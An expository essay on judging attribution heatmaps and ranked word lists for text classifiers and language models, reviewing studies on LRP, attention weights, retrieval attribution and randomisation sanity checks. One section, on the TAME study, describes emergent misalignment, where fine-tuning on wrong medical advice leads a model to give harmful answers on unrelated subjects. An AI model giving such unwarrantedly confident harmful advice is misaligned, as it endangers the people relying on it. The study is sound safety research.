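Settling definitions is normal practice, and it clearly worked. The resulting agreement shows that two people can learn to apply the same rules, but not that the rules describe the model correctly. A developer who opens a heatmap for the first time is in the same position as the annotators before their discussion. The agreement figures also leave out GAIA2, whose inputs are about a hundred times as long as the others and presumably the hardest to read.

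### Who decides which word is relevant?

To say that a word received too little relevance, a reader needs an idea of how much it should have received, and in which direction. The word's meaning to a person doesn't settle this, because it doesn't determine the word's effect in a network. If an instruction forbids commas, a reader might expect the word "commas" to count against producing one. But the ban could work mainly through "not allowed", while "commas" makes the model more likely to produce a comma.

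Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use that answer. The instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model still used the word and in 13% of the cases where it did not. In most failures, the instruction lowered the probability too little or barely changed it.

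So "commas" may have had two opposing effects on the small model that cancelled out. If so, calling the word underweighted would be wrong, because it mattered a good deal.

Tan and colleagues also report, in comparing attribution methods on this error, that AttnLRP gave high importance to words such as "not allowed" and "commas". If "commas" was important and not blue, it must have been red, which would mean that it pushed the model towards the comma. An easy test would be to run the prompt without the instruction, as Rana did, and then with only "commas" masked.

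Rana also shows why a pattern found in failures has to be checked in successes. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures on its own. Tan and colleagues drew their failure patterns from errors and used larger models' correct choices as a comparison. Those patterns don't show how often the small model gives the "right" word little relevance and still gets the answer right.

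The label "irrelevant" has the same problem. One EvalPlus task asks for a function that lists the even digits between two numbers, a and b, and one of its examples gives the larger number first. Qwen3-0.6B started the range at a instead of at the smaller number. The heatmap highlighted "(a" in the prompt, which Tan and colleagues call an irrelevant token, although it names one of the function's two inputs. A better description, which the heatmap supports well, is that the model copied the inputs in the order given and ignored the example showing that the first could be larger.

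### Judging the method by the word "commas"

Tan and colleagues also used gradients and the version of LRP that holds attention constant to explain the comma error. Gradients put the strongest colours on words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of LRP highlighted the words of the ban. The researchers took this as a sign that gradients were less faithful here.

This inference assumes that the model's choice depended on the ban, which is odd because the model had just broken it. Highlighting "Shakespearean" may also make sense, since a request for that style could easily make commas more likely. The heatmap is therefore not enough to establish that gradients were the worse method, though they may well have been.

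*ReFilter* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved passages. It calls the system's token weights "more faithful" because they emphasise the words that contain the answer, in this case "Iraq".

Tan and colleagues get much better evidence from masking. For 60 errors from all four tests, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

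| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with constant attention | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This result depends on what the model does rather than on anyone's judgment of which words look sensible. It gives good reason to prefer LRP to gradients for finding the words that sustain an error, but little reason to prefer one version of LRP to the other.

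The test is still easier to pass than it sounds, because the model only has to stop predicting the wrong token, not predict the right one. If the wrong and right tokens had nearly equal scores, masking almost anything might be enough. A row for randomly masked tokens would have shown how often that happens. Gradient scores also usually have no sign, so some of the tokens masked first may have supported the right answer.

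The test also doesn't support the praise for highlighting "commas". A method scores well on it by finding words that push the model towards the error, but a reader who is pleased to see "commas" highlighted expects that word to push the model away from the error.

In their 2025 comparison of methods, Arras and colleagues used a contrastive target for which the word a heatmap should highlight is less open to dispute. The target was the score of the verb form a model chose, singular or plural, minus the score of the other form. Because the verb form depends on the subject, they checked whether the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance. They had about 29,000 samples and used only those the model got right.

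For Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases and gradients in 28%, hardly better than the 24% for random scores. But on the smaller BERT model, the two methods tied at 78%. On the smaller GPT-2 model, AttnLRP reached 71%, while ALTI-Logit, a method that adds up the contributions of a model's layers, reached 87%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed so much between model families, and they did not test Qwen3.

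They also tried a rule that many readers of heatmaps probably follow without thinking, which is that the subject and nothing else should be red. Judged token by token against this rule, every version of LRP did worse than chance. A red word in a contrastive heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the word should be red, even when the model's answer is correct.

### Retrieved passages

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to a language model's prompt. A heatmap of such a prompt is meant to show which passages the model's answer came from.

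In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven attribution methods on 48 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They used each method to explain the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to the whole response, including its reasoning. They then ranked the sentences of the passages by relevance and selected the top ones, up to 30% of the text. For 87.5% of the questions, the sentences selected with AttnLRP included every sentence that people had marked as evidence, the highest share among the seven methods.

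They also masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps and measured how quickly the response became less probable, to test how well each method identified the words the model needed. AttnLRP's highlights agreed best with people's, but it came last on this test, scoring 0.155 against 0.028 for the best method (lower is better).

AttnLRP's 87.5% puts it only one question ahead of two other methods, so its first place means little. Its last place in the masking test is more informative. DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' own method, had an advantage in that test because it is built around the same kind of masking. That may explain why DeltaTrace won, but not why AttnLRP fell behind the other five.

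AttnLRP had done well in Tan and colleagues' masking test, where it had to explain a single choice between two tokens. Whole responses may be harder to explain because evidence from the passages reaches the answer through the model's reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, argues that existing methods capture this route only partly. Tan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by switching off the models' reasoning on all tests except GAIA2. When they switched it on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same labels.

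For long prompts, scoring whole passages can be more useful than scoring single words. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, scored each passage by leaving out different combinations of passages and measuring how the probability of the answer's tokens changed. They scored single words for the search component, which ranks the passages.

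The word scores suggested that the search components mostly match keywords. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the highest-scoring words for one search component and about 50% for the other. On one set of questions, 99% of the question words ranked in the top half of the passage's tokens by score for one component, but only 30% did for the other. The 30% figure is weak support for keyword matching, although some question words may not have appeared in the passages.

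According to the passage scores, the passage that the search component ranked first was often not among the three that most influenced the answer. This happened in 16% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the models and questions. With ten passages, the figure would be roughly 60% to 70% for a language model unaffected by the ranking, so the upper end of the range is about what chance would give. With the same questions and search component, the figure was 77.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 40.5% for Gemma 3 12B.

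## What ranked word lists add across many documents

A heatmap can show that a classifier relied on the name "henry" in one post about space, but not whether it does so regularly. Finding out from heatmaps alone would mean reading hundreds of them. A ranked word list can combine the scores from the whole collection. Because ten or thirty words summarize thousands of documents, the way the researcher combines the scores matters a lot.

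### Maximum, sum and mean

To build a list, the researcher chooses a target, such as the score for medicine, and uses an attribution method to score every word in every document for that target. Each word now has as many scores as it has occurrences, and the researcher has to reduce them to one number before sorting. The usual choices are the highest score, the sum and the mean. Here is an invented example with medicine as the target:

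| Word | Relevance at each occurrence | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 3.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | **3.0** | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| doctor | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.2 | **5.0** | 1.0 |
| sciatica | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

Each rule puts a different word first. The maximum finds words that had a strong effect at least once, which is useful when looking for shortcuts, but one odd document can put a word at the top. The sum finds the words that contributed most over the whole collection, but it favours common words. If "the" occurred a hundred times with a relevance of 0.06, its sum of 6.0 would place it above "doctor". The mean removes the advantage of common words, but a word that occurs only once can rank first.

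Ranking words by mean relevance can give a different order from ranking them by summed relevance only if the researcher divides each word's sum by the number of times that word occurs. Dividing every sum by the number of documents in the collection leaves the order unchanged.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, tried to avoid both problems. They used a method that marks a word as an "anchor" if the classifier nearly always keeps its prediction as long as that word stays, whatever happens to the others. Their score for a word is

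(1/α) × (its share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all other words),

where α is the assumed probability that a marked anchor is a real one. Suppose α is 0.5, and "the" makes up 4% of the anchors and 5% of the other words. It scores 2 × 4% − 5% = 3%. A word that makes up 3% of the anchors but only 0.1% of the other words scores 5.9%, so it ranks above "the" despite being an anchor less often.

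In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) first averaged each word's scores and found that some very rare words ranked highest by accident. They therefore subtract λ/log(1 + c) from each word's score, where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 1.44λ and a word that occurs a hundred times loses 0.22λ.

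A word that supports the target in half the documents and opposes it in the other half can have a total score of zero, because its positive and negative scores cancel. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) adds absolute scores instead, which keeps such words on the list but no longer shows whether they supported or opposed the target.

### The newsgroup lists

Arras and colleagues made lists for their convolutional network and their linear classifier. For each target class, they ran LRP on all the test posts, whatever class the posts belonged to, and kept the thirty words with the highest relevance. They used the maximum, so a word needed only one high score to get in. The network's lists begin like this:

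| Target | First five words and their relevance |
|---|---|
| Space | spacecraft (11.0), orbit (10.8), NASA (8.6), Mars (7.8), moon (7.1) |
| Medicine | symptoms (7.3), treatments (6.6), medication (6.4), osteopathy (6.3), ulcers (6.2) |
| Graphics | Graphics (6.9), raytracing (6.8), graphics (6.8), polygon (6.5), animation (6.3) |

Some of the words, such as "SMOS", which is tenth on the space list, never occurred in the training posts, so counting words in the training data could not have found them. As with "weightlessness", the network could use them because of their embeddings. The thirty entries for space are only 26 different words, since "moon", "shuttle", "space" and "NASA" each appear twice with different capitalization, which the network treats as separate words.

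The linear classifier's lists contain some words that have no obvious connection with the topic. Arras and colleagues looked up how often four of them occurred:

| Word | Place on the list | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| she | 20th for medicine | 18 times in a single medical test post |
| pat | 7th for space | In 16 of the twenty groups in the training data, but 54.1% of occurrences were in the space group |
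| henry | 13th for space | 201 times in the training data, 79.1% of them in the space group |
| nicho | 20th for space | In nine training posts, all in the space group |

If names were spread evenly over the groups, about 5% of the occurrences of "henry" would be in the space group. The actual share is almost sixteen times as high, which shows a bias in the dataset. The classifier learned to associate a person's name with space, a pattern that is useless outside these newsgroups. "Pat" looks like a weaker case of the same bias.

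"Nicho" scores highly because of both bias and rarity. It appears in only nine training posts, so the classifier's adjustment for rarity multiplies each occurrence by about 8.0, and even a modest weight gives the name a high score.

"She" is different because its place on the list comes mainly from one post that repeats it 18 times. The relevance score is correct, since the word did add a lot to that post's medicine score, but it doesn't show that the classifier generally treats "she" as strong evidence for medicine. The classifier must have given the word a positive weight, so it may also be slightly biased, but a count from one test post cannot show what happened in training.

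To separate the two explanations, one can sort the list again by the mean. "She" should fall a long way if it depends on one post, while "henry" and "nicho" should stay high if the classifier gives them large weights. The training counts then show whether the word was more common in one class.

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is less affected by such regularities. The lists support this, but the network may seem less affected by names partly because it cannot distinguish those missing from the word2vec table. Every missing word enters the network as the same row of zeros.

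The lists are also a poor way to compare attribution methods. In the published version of the paper, Arras and colleagues made lists with both LRP and sensitivity analysis and saw no difference in quality. But the two methods often disagreed when the researchers compared the network's most relevant words within each of 1,165 posts about space, medicine and graphics. Both methods put the same word first in 81.9% of the posts, but they agreed on the top two words in 42.6% and on the top four in only 4.0%. A list for the whole collection keeps only the most extreme scores and hides most of this disagreement.

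### Do the words on a list matter to the model?

For a linear classifier, a high relevance score comes straight from the model's calculation, so there is little doubt that the model used "henry". With other models, a suspicious word count is not enough to show that the model used the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten word patterns associated with one of these answers in the training data. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, and measured whether the associated answer became less probable.

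BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. In the data, this pattern multiplied the odds of a particular answer by about ten, but the test did not show that either model relied on it. The rewriting sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each pattern. Still, the data was the same for both models, so it could not have caused the difference between them.

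Relevance lists can do better than counts because they include information about the model. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, tested this on a BERT model that detects toxic comments. They compared a list of ten words built from gradient scores with ten words strongly associated with toxic comments in the training data, and with 13 identity terms from earlier research that people had suspected of triggering the model. They inserted each word at random places in 10,000 harmless comments, then masked the same words in toxic ones.

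| List | Average rise in toxicity probability after inserting a word | Average fall after masking a word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | 41 points | 34 points |
| Association in the training data | 31 points | 22 points |
| Identity terms | 6 points | 12 points |

Inserting the identity terms had little effect on average, even though they seemed likely to cause trouble, so they are a good warning against relying on intuition. The other two lists are closer than the averages suggest, because individual words on the association list varied widely in their effects.

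A single list can still miss a shortcut that involves several words. Ebert and colleagues found that at least 12% of the film reviews in a popular dataset contain a rating such as "4/10", which reveals whether the review is positive or negative. A "3" or a "10" on its own means little, and a list for all negative reviews would probably begin with words like "terrible" and "worst". So the researchers grouped 2,500 reviews that the model had classified as negative by their highest-scoring words, then listed the top words of each group. One group's list was "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". About 98% of the reviews in that group contained a rating, but the group included only half of all the reviews with a rating.

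Wang and colleagues used a second dataset to separate shortcuts from words that ought to matter. "Great" helps judge any kind of review, while "Spielberg" might help only with films. But a word that helps with only one kind of review can still be legitimate, as "delicious" is for restaurants, so they also replaced the remaining suspected shortcuts with near-synonyms. In one kitchen-product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive, which is hard to defend as a judgement about the product.

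### Word clouds

A word cloud is a ranked list that shows importance by word size instead of order. It is quick to read, but as with heatmaps, precise comparisons are difficult and long words take up extra space.

Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, made clouds for paragraphs from scientific papers on ten types of cancer. They compared three ways of choosing the words:

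- adding up each word's frequency, adjusted for how common the word is across the collection;
- adding up its LRP scores from a linear classifier that recognised the cancer type;
- comparing the share of paragraphs that contain the word in one class with the share in other classes.

The first method showed "patients" prominently in the lung cancer word cloud, though papers on every type of cancer mention patients. LRP produced more distinctive words, but "patients" still ranked fairly high. The classifier gave the word a small weight, but it occurred so often that its contributions added up, as they do for "the" when scores are summed.

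Horn and colleagues score each word by multiplying its classifier weight by its value in each document and adding up the results. They explain that ranking words by weight alone can favor those that identify a class perfectly but occur in so few documents that they reveal little about the class as a whole.

They recommend the third method for exploring a new collection because it is fast and needs no classifier. But since it involves no model, it cannot show what a model relies on. The two kinds of cloud look alike, so the caption should identify which one is shown.

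People can misread a word cloud even when they understand every word in it. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) used LRP to make a cloud for each of the 30 filters in a convolutional network, showing the phrases that activated that filter. Crowdworkers then judged whether each cloud expressed a positive or negative opinion of a restaurant. Some called one cloud positive, although the network used that filter more as evidence for a negative review. They could not have seen this from the cloud, which showed only what the filter detected and left out how the next layer used it.

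The workers' judgements were still useful. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the filters by how well the workers' answers matched the network's use of them. Switching off the ten best-matching filters made the classifier much worse, while switching off the ten worst-matching ones improved it slightly.

They also repeated the exercise on a classifier for atheism and Christianity posts. Its word clouds for atheism contained many names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". After they switched off about 14 of the 30 filters based on the workers' votes, the classifier's F-score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion.

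But with a classifier for abusive language, following the workers' votes increased its bias against women. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had reasonably judged these relevant to abuse. One annotator then switched off every filter that involved gendered words, which mostly reduced the bias but also lowered accuracy.

### TAME: a list of training tokens

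Fine-tuning, or further training, on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a more recent study, *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) used a ranked list to investigate which tokens in the bad examples were responsible. They studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on wrong medical advice, and repeated the work with a Qwen model.

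The methods described so far explain one output by scoring the words of the input. TAME instead scores the tokens of the training answers, 409,330 in all, by how much more probable fine-tuning made each of them:

score = log(probability after fine-tuning) − log(probability before).

If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the token scores log 4, or about 1.39. The score is calculated without using the model's outputs on unrelated subjects, so a high score does not show that the token causes harmful answers on those subjects.

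In Llama, the top 5% of tokens had 32% of the total positive score, and few of the top tokens were medical words. Masud and Parvez noticed words of reassurance ("completely", "safe", "fine"), words that downplay ("just", "unnecessary") and generalisations ("usually", "all"). They interpreted these as a vocabulary of unwarranted certainty and compiled a word list to measure it. Words on that list made up 5.3% of all tokens but had 12.9% of the score among the top 1%. The pattern in Qwen was similar.

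Alternatively, words like "completely" might rank highly just because they are hard to predict. No probability can exceed 1, so a token that already had a probability of 0.9 can score at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while one that started at 0.01 can score up to 4.6.

To check this, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five equal groups by how predictable they were before fine-tuning. Within each group, they compared the share of certainty words among the top-scoring tokens with their share in the whole group. A ratio of 1 means certainty words were as common among the top-scoring tokens as in the whole group.

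| Model | Most predictable | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group | Least predictable | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.10 |

The pattern persisted in Llama but mostly disappeared in Qwen, where some of it remained among the less predictable tokens. But when Masud and Parvez also removed changes that affected a whole answer at once, Qwen's median fell to 0.77, compared with 1.49 for Llama.

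They then tested the ranking by fine-tuning smaller Llama and Qwen models on the same medical advice without training them to predict the top-ranked 40% of tokens. These tokens stayed in the text, so the models could still read them. For comparison, they did the same with a random 40% of tokens. Each model answered eight non-medical questions a hundred times, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
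|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the top 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The effect is large in both model families, and the random comparison shows that training on a random 60% of the tokens was not enough to prevent the harm.

### The ranking and the theme

In the masking experiment, leaving out the high-scoring tokens prevented most of the harm, which is evidence that the ranking identifies tokens that help cause it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the theme of unwarranted certainty explains the harm. Words on the certainty list made up 5.3% of the tokens, so even if the mask covered all of them, they were only about 13% of the tokens it removed. Any of the other masked words could have been responsible.

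Masking worked at least as well in Qwen as in Llama, although in Qwen the theme had largely failed the control for predictability. The two models' word scores had a correlation of 0.72, so largely the same words ranked highly in both, even though the same description did not fit both models.

Masud and Parvez offer some further evidence for the theme. After masking, the small Llama model became much worse at predicting certainty words in new examples of bad advice, but only slightly worse at predicting medical words. They take this to mean that the model missed the overconfident tone but still learned the medical content. However, a model can predict the word "insulin" well without learning any false advice about insulin.

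The certainty list also mixes tone with content. It includes "not", "safe", "skip", "ignore" and "unnecessary". In a sentence like "It is safe to skip the antibiotics", "safe" and "skip" make the advice wrong. A reader could just as well call the theme "telling people that they don't need treatment", which has little to do with confidence.

Havaldar and colleagues show how easily such themes come to mind. They used a statistical method to group words that occur together into topics, added up the relevance within each topic, and named the topics after looking at the top 15 to 20 words. They found a unifying theme in every topic, but the themes came from the texts and would have been just as easy to name if the model had used only one or two words from each topic.

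In TAME's ranking, the top 40% contained more surprising tokens than the random 40%, so masking it removed more of what the models had to learn. The models may have become safer because they learned less of the bad advice. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and suggest comparing against a mask of equally surprising tokens. They also trained only one model per condition, used small models and a single kind of bad advice, and did not try masking less than 40%.

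Testing the theme would take a different experiment. Researchers could mask only the certainty words and compare the result with masking equally surprising words from outside the list. Better still, they could write two versions of the same wrong advice, one confident and one hesitant, and train a model on each. If confidence spreads the harm, the hesitant version should do much less damage.

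## Why a convincing heatmap can be wrong

An attribution method that ignored the classifier could still produce a convincing heatmap. On a medical post, it could highlight "symptoms", "treatment" and "dose" in red. A person would use these words to recognise a medical post, but the classifier may have used others. The more often such a method would produce a sensible heatmap, the less a sensible heatmap counts as evidence that an attribution method works.

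### How much a sensible heatmap proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after = odds before × P(sensible heatmap | faithful method) / P(sensible heatmap | unfaithful method).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the classifier really does rely on medical words, that a faithful method then gives a sensible heatmap 90% of the time, and that the reader starts with even odds. The result depends almost entirely on what the unfaithful method would have done (the numbers are invented):

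| Behaviour of the unfaithful method | Chance of a sensible heatmap | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the method is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours words at random | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| Tends to favour topical words in any document | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Always colours the most topical words | 100% | 0.9 | 47% |

Looking at a heatmap is therefore a decent way to rule out noise, including noise from a programming error. But it is nearly useless for detecting the second kind of method, which is more worrying. Most of a document consists of words like "the" and "of", so any method that favours rare words will highlight the topical ones.

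A method that tends to favour topical words does so in every document, so later heatmaps add very little evidence. Ten sensible heatmaps with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the probability to 76% only if they were independent.

The calculation also assumed that the classifier was sensible, which is often what the reader wants to find out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the classifier relies on a shortcut, and that if it does, a faithful heatmap would look sensible only 10% of the time. A faithful method then gives a sensible heatmap in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of cases, compared with 80% for the method that favours topical words. Seeing a sensible heatmap therefore lowers the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 45%.

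### A check must be able to fail

A check supports a claim only if its result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Inspecting heatmaps rarely meets this condition because the reader can blame any odd heatmap on the classifier rather than on the explanation method. This happened when a heatmap for the linear newsgroup classifier coloured the word "the".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recall the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine from the eighteenth century with a human player hidden inside. Its builder, Wolfgang von Kempelen, opened it to show the audience the gears, but the player moved out of sight, so nothing they saw could have exposed the trick.

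They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first activated an internal feature for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the Texas step, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

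Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that even this check has a weakness, because the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude. But the new answer came from Claude itself, so the check could still have revealed an error in the substitute.

### A sensible heatmap made without the model

A heatmap can look right while depending very little on a model, as a recent method shows. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) is a method for visualising how much each token of a prompt contributes to a language model's predictions. It looks up each word in GloVe, a ready-made table of embeddings, and adds the embeddings into one vector for the prompt. It then removes one word at a time and scores how far the vector turns, how much its length changes, and the individual numbers in the word's embedding. The word's importance is the product of these three scores.

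VISTA calculates the heatmap without using the language model, so the same prompt gets the same heatmap whether the user is asking about a good model, a biased one or one with random weights. Ahmed and colleagues call the method "model-agnostic", but that term usually describes methods like LIME, which work with any model because they only need to run it.

VISTA's scores look reasonable. For "The AI system processes natural language effectively", the paper gives "AI" a score of 10.60, "processes" 6.94, "language" 4.24 and "The" 0.0018. Many language models may well rely on the same words, but VISTA couldn't reveal a model that didn't. VISTA might be useful for describing what a prompt is about, which is closer to how the paper's conclusion presents it.

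The published numbers cannot even have come from VISTA's own formulas. The first score is

(1 − cos θ)/2,

where θ is the angle by which the prompt's vector turns when the word is removed. A score above 0.5 means a turn of more than 90 degrees. For that to happen, the word must contribute more than the vector's whole length in the vector's own direction. Five of the seven words have scores above 0.5, and the scores of the other two also imply positive contributions. The parts would then add up to more than five times the whole. Perhaps the figures were only meant as an illustration, but a reader who judges them by whether "AI" comes first and "The" comes last would never notice.

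### The argument over attention weights

Attention weights are a harder case because they do come from the model. In the late 2010s, researchers often coloured words by attention weight and treated the result as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks, which process a text in order and build an internal state for each word. An attention layer then takes a weighted average of those states.

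In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a negative film review, the attention weights made "waste" look largely responsible for the verdict. They kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for very different weights that gave the same output, and found a set that emphasized "was". Most people would accept the first heatmap and reject the second, but the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights.

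They also compared attention with gradients and with word ablation, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. It rose to about 0.65 on the same posts when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately. This suggests that the correlation is low because the recurrent network mixes information between words. When the attention layer assigns a weight to the state for "was", that state already contains information about the words around it.

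In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked those weights separately for each review, after training, so no network had computed them. Reviews in that collection average 179 tokens, and many different weightings of 179 states produce the same single number.

They therefore trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. This worked on several datasets, though the attention could not move as far from the original as in the earlier search. Next, they gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation, and measured its F-score:

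| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative network's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention was a better guide than equal weights on every dataset, and the alternative was a much worse guide on three of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention has learned something meaningful about the link between words and answers. That seems right, but weights score well on this test when they point to words that are useful for the task. A network that relied on a useless word would score badly even if its attention faithfully showed that reliance.

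They also found that some of the datasets were poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. With attention fixed at equal weights, the F-score on the baseball and hockey posts fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Learned attention weights added little there, so the low correlations on those posts are not very surprising.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative attention weights are a concern for anyone seeking the one faithful explanation, and they defend attention mainly as one explanation among several. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that larger weights only noisily predicted larger effects on the output. Rankings based on gradients often did better. Researchers still use attention for highlighting despite these findings,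 as Carvallo and colleagues did in the medical abstracts they showed to experts in their 2025 study.

### Heatmaps of models that have learned nothing

The best-known evidence against judging heatmaps by eye comes from work on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should become unrecognizable.

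Guided backpropagation is a popular gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It still produced practically the same picture of a bird when every layer was random. Plain gradients passed the test. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were random, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original.

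Adebayo and colleagues then compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in any image without a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. A person who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap naturally thinks that the classifier relied on the bird.

In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. For handwritten digits, several methods still produced heatmaps that clearly showed the digit, and an analyst might have accepted them as real explanations.

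These results may not carry over to text, which has no outlines. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test with integrated gradients on a BERT model that judged film reviews. The scores stopped resembling the originals as soon as the top layer was random. Their explanation is that a word's score is a sum over the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative amounts cancel out and, unlike in an image, no visible pattern of the input survives. They used only a few sentences.

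In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study, with four datasets and four models related to BERT, and got a less reassuring result. For each text, they took the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores and compared these sets between models. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets would overlap by about 14%.

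| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between a trained and an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

With plain gradients, a trained model's top words matched an untrained model's as well as they matched another trained model's. SHAP distinguished trained from untrained models much better. But the "untrained" models still contained the large part that had already learned from ordinary text, because Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above it. That part probably responds more strongly to "dreadful" than to "the", even when the layers above it are random.

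The two text studies probably disagree because Zafar and colleagues converted the gradient methods' scores to unsigned sizes, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the sign. Randomising the top layers may mostly change which class a word supports without changing how strongly the model reacts to it. This fits the image study, where the ranking by size for integrated gradients survived randomisation much better than the ranking by signed score. If this explanation is right, a single-colour heatmap is more likely than a red-and-blue one to look right for the wrong reasons.

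Later results also vary with the model and the method. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the test on a classifier trained to have more robust explanations. The overlap with the untrained model was 12% to 28%, compared with 41% to 56% between trained models. *Double Trouble* (2021) tested a variant of word ablation that replaces the removed word with words suggested by a separate language model. Randomising the classifier changed the sign of 62% of the variant's scores for film sentences, compared with 71% for plain ablation. The variant's figure was probably lower because part of each score came from the language model, which was not randomised.

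A method can pass a randomisation test without being faithful. For example, a program that drew new random colours for every model would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, such as the choice of task or how the researchers processed the scores.

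*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of explaining models. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for chance. In the paper's similar example, a simple classifier trained on the internal states of a BERT model with entirely random weights could still predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

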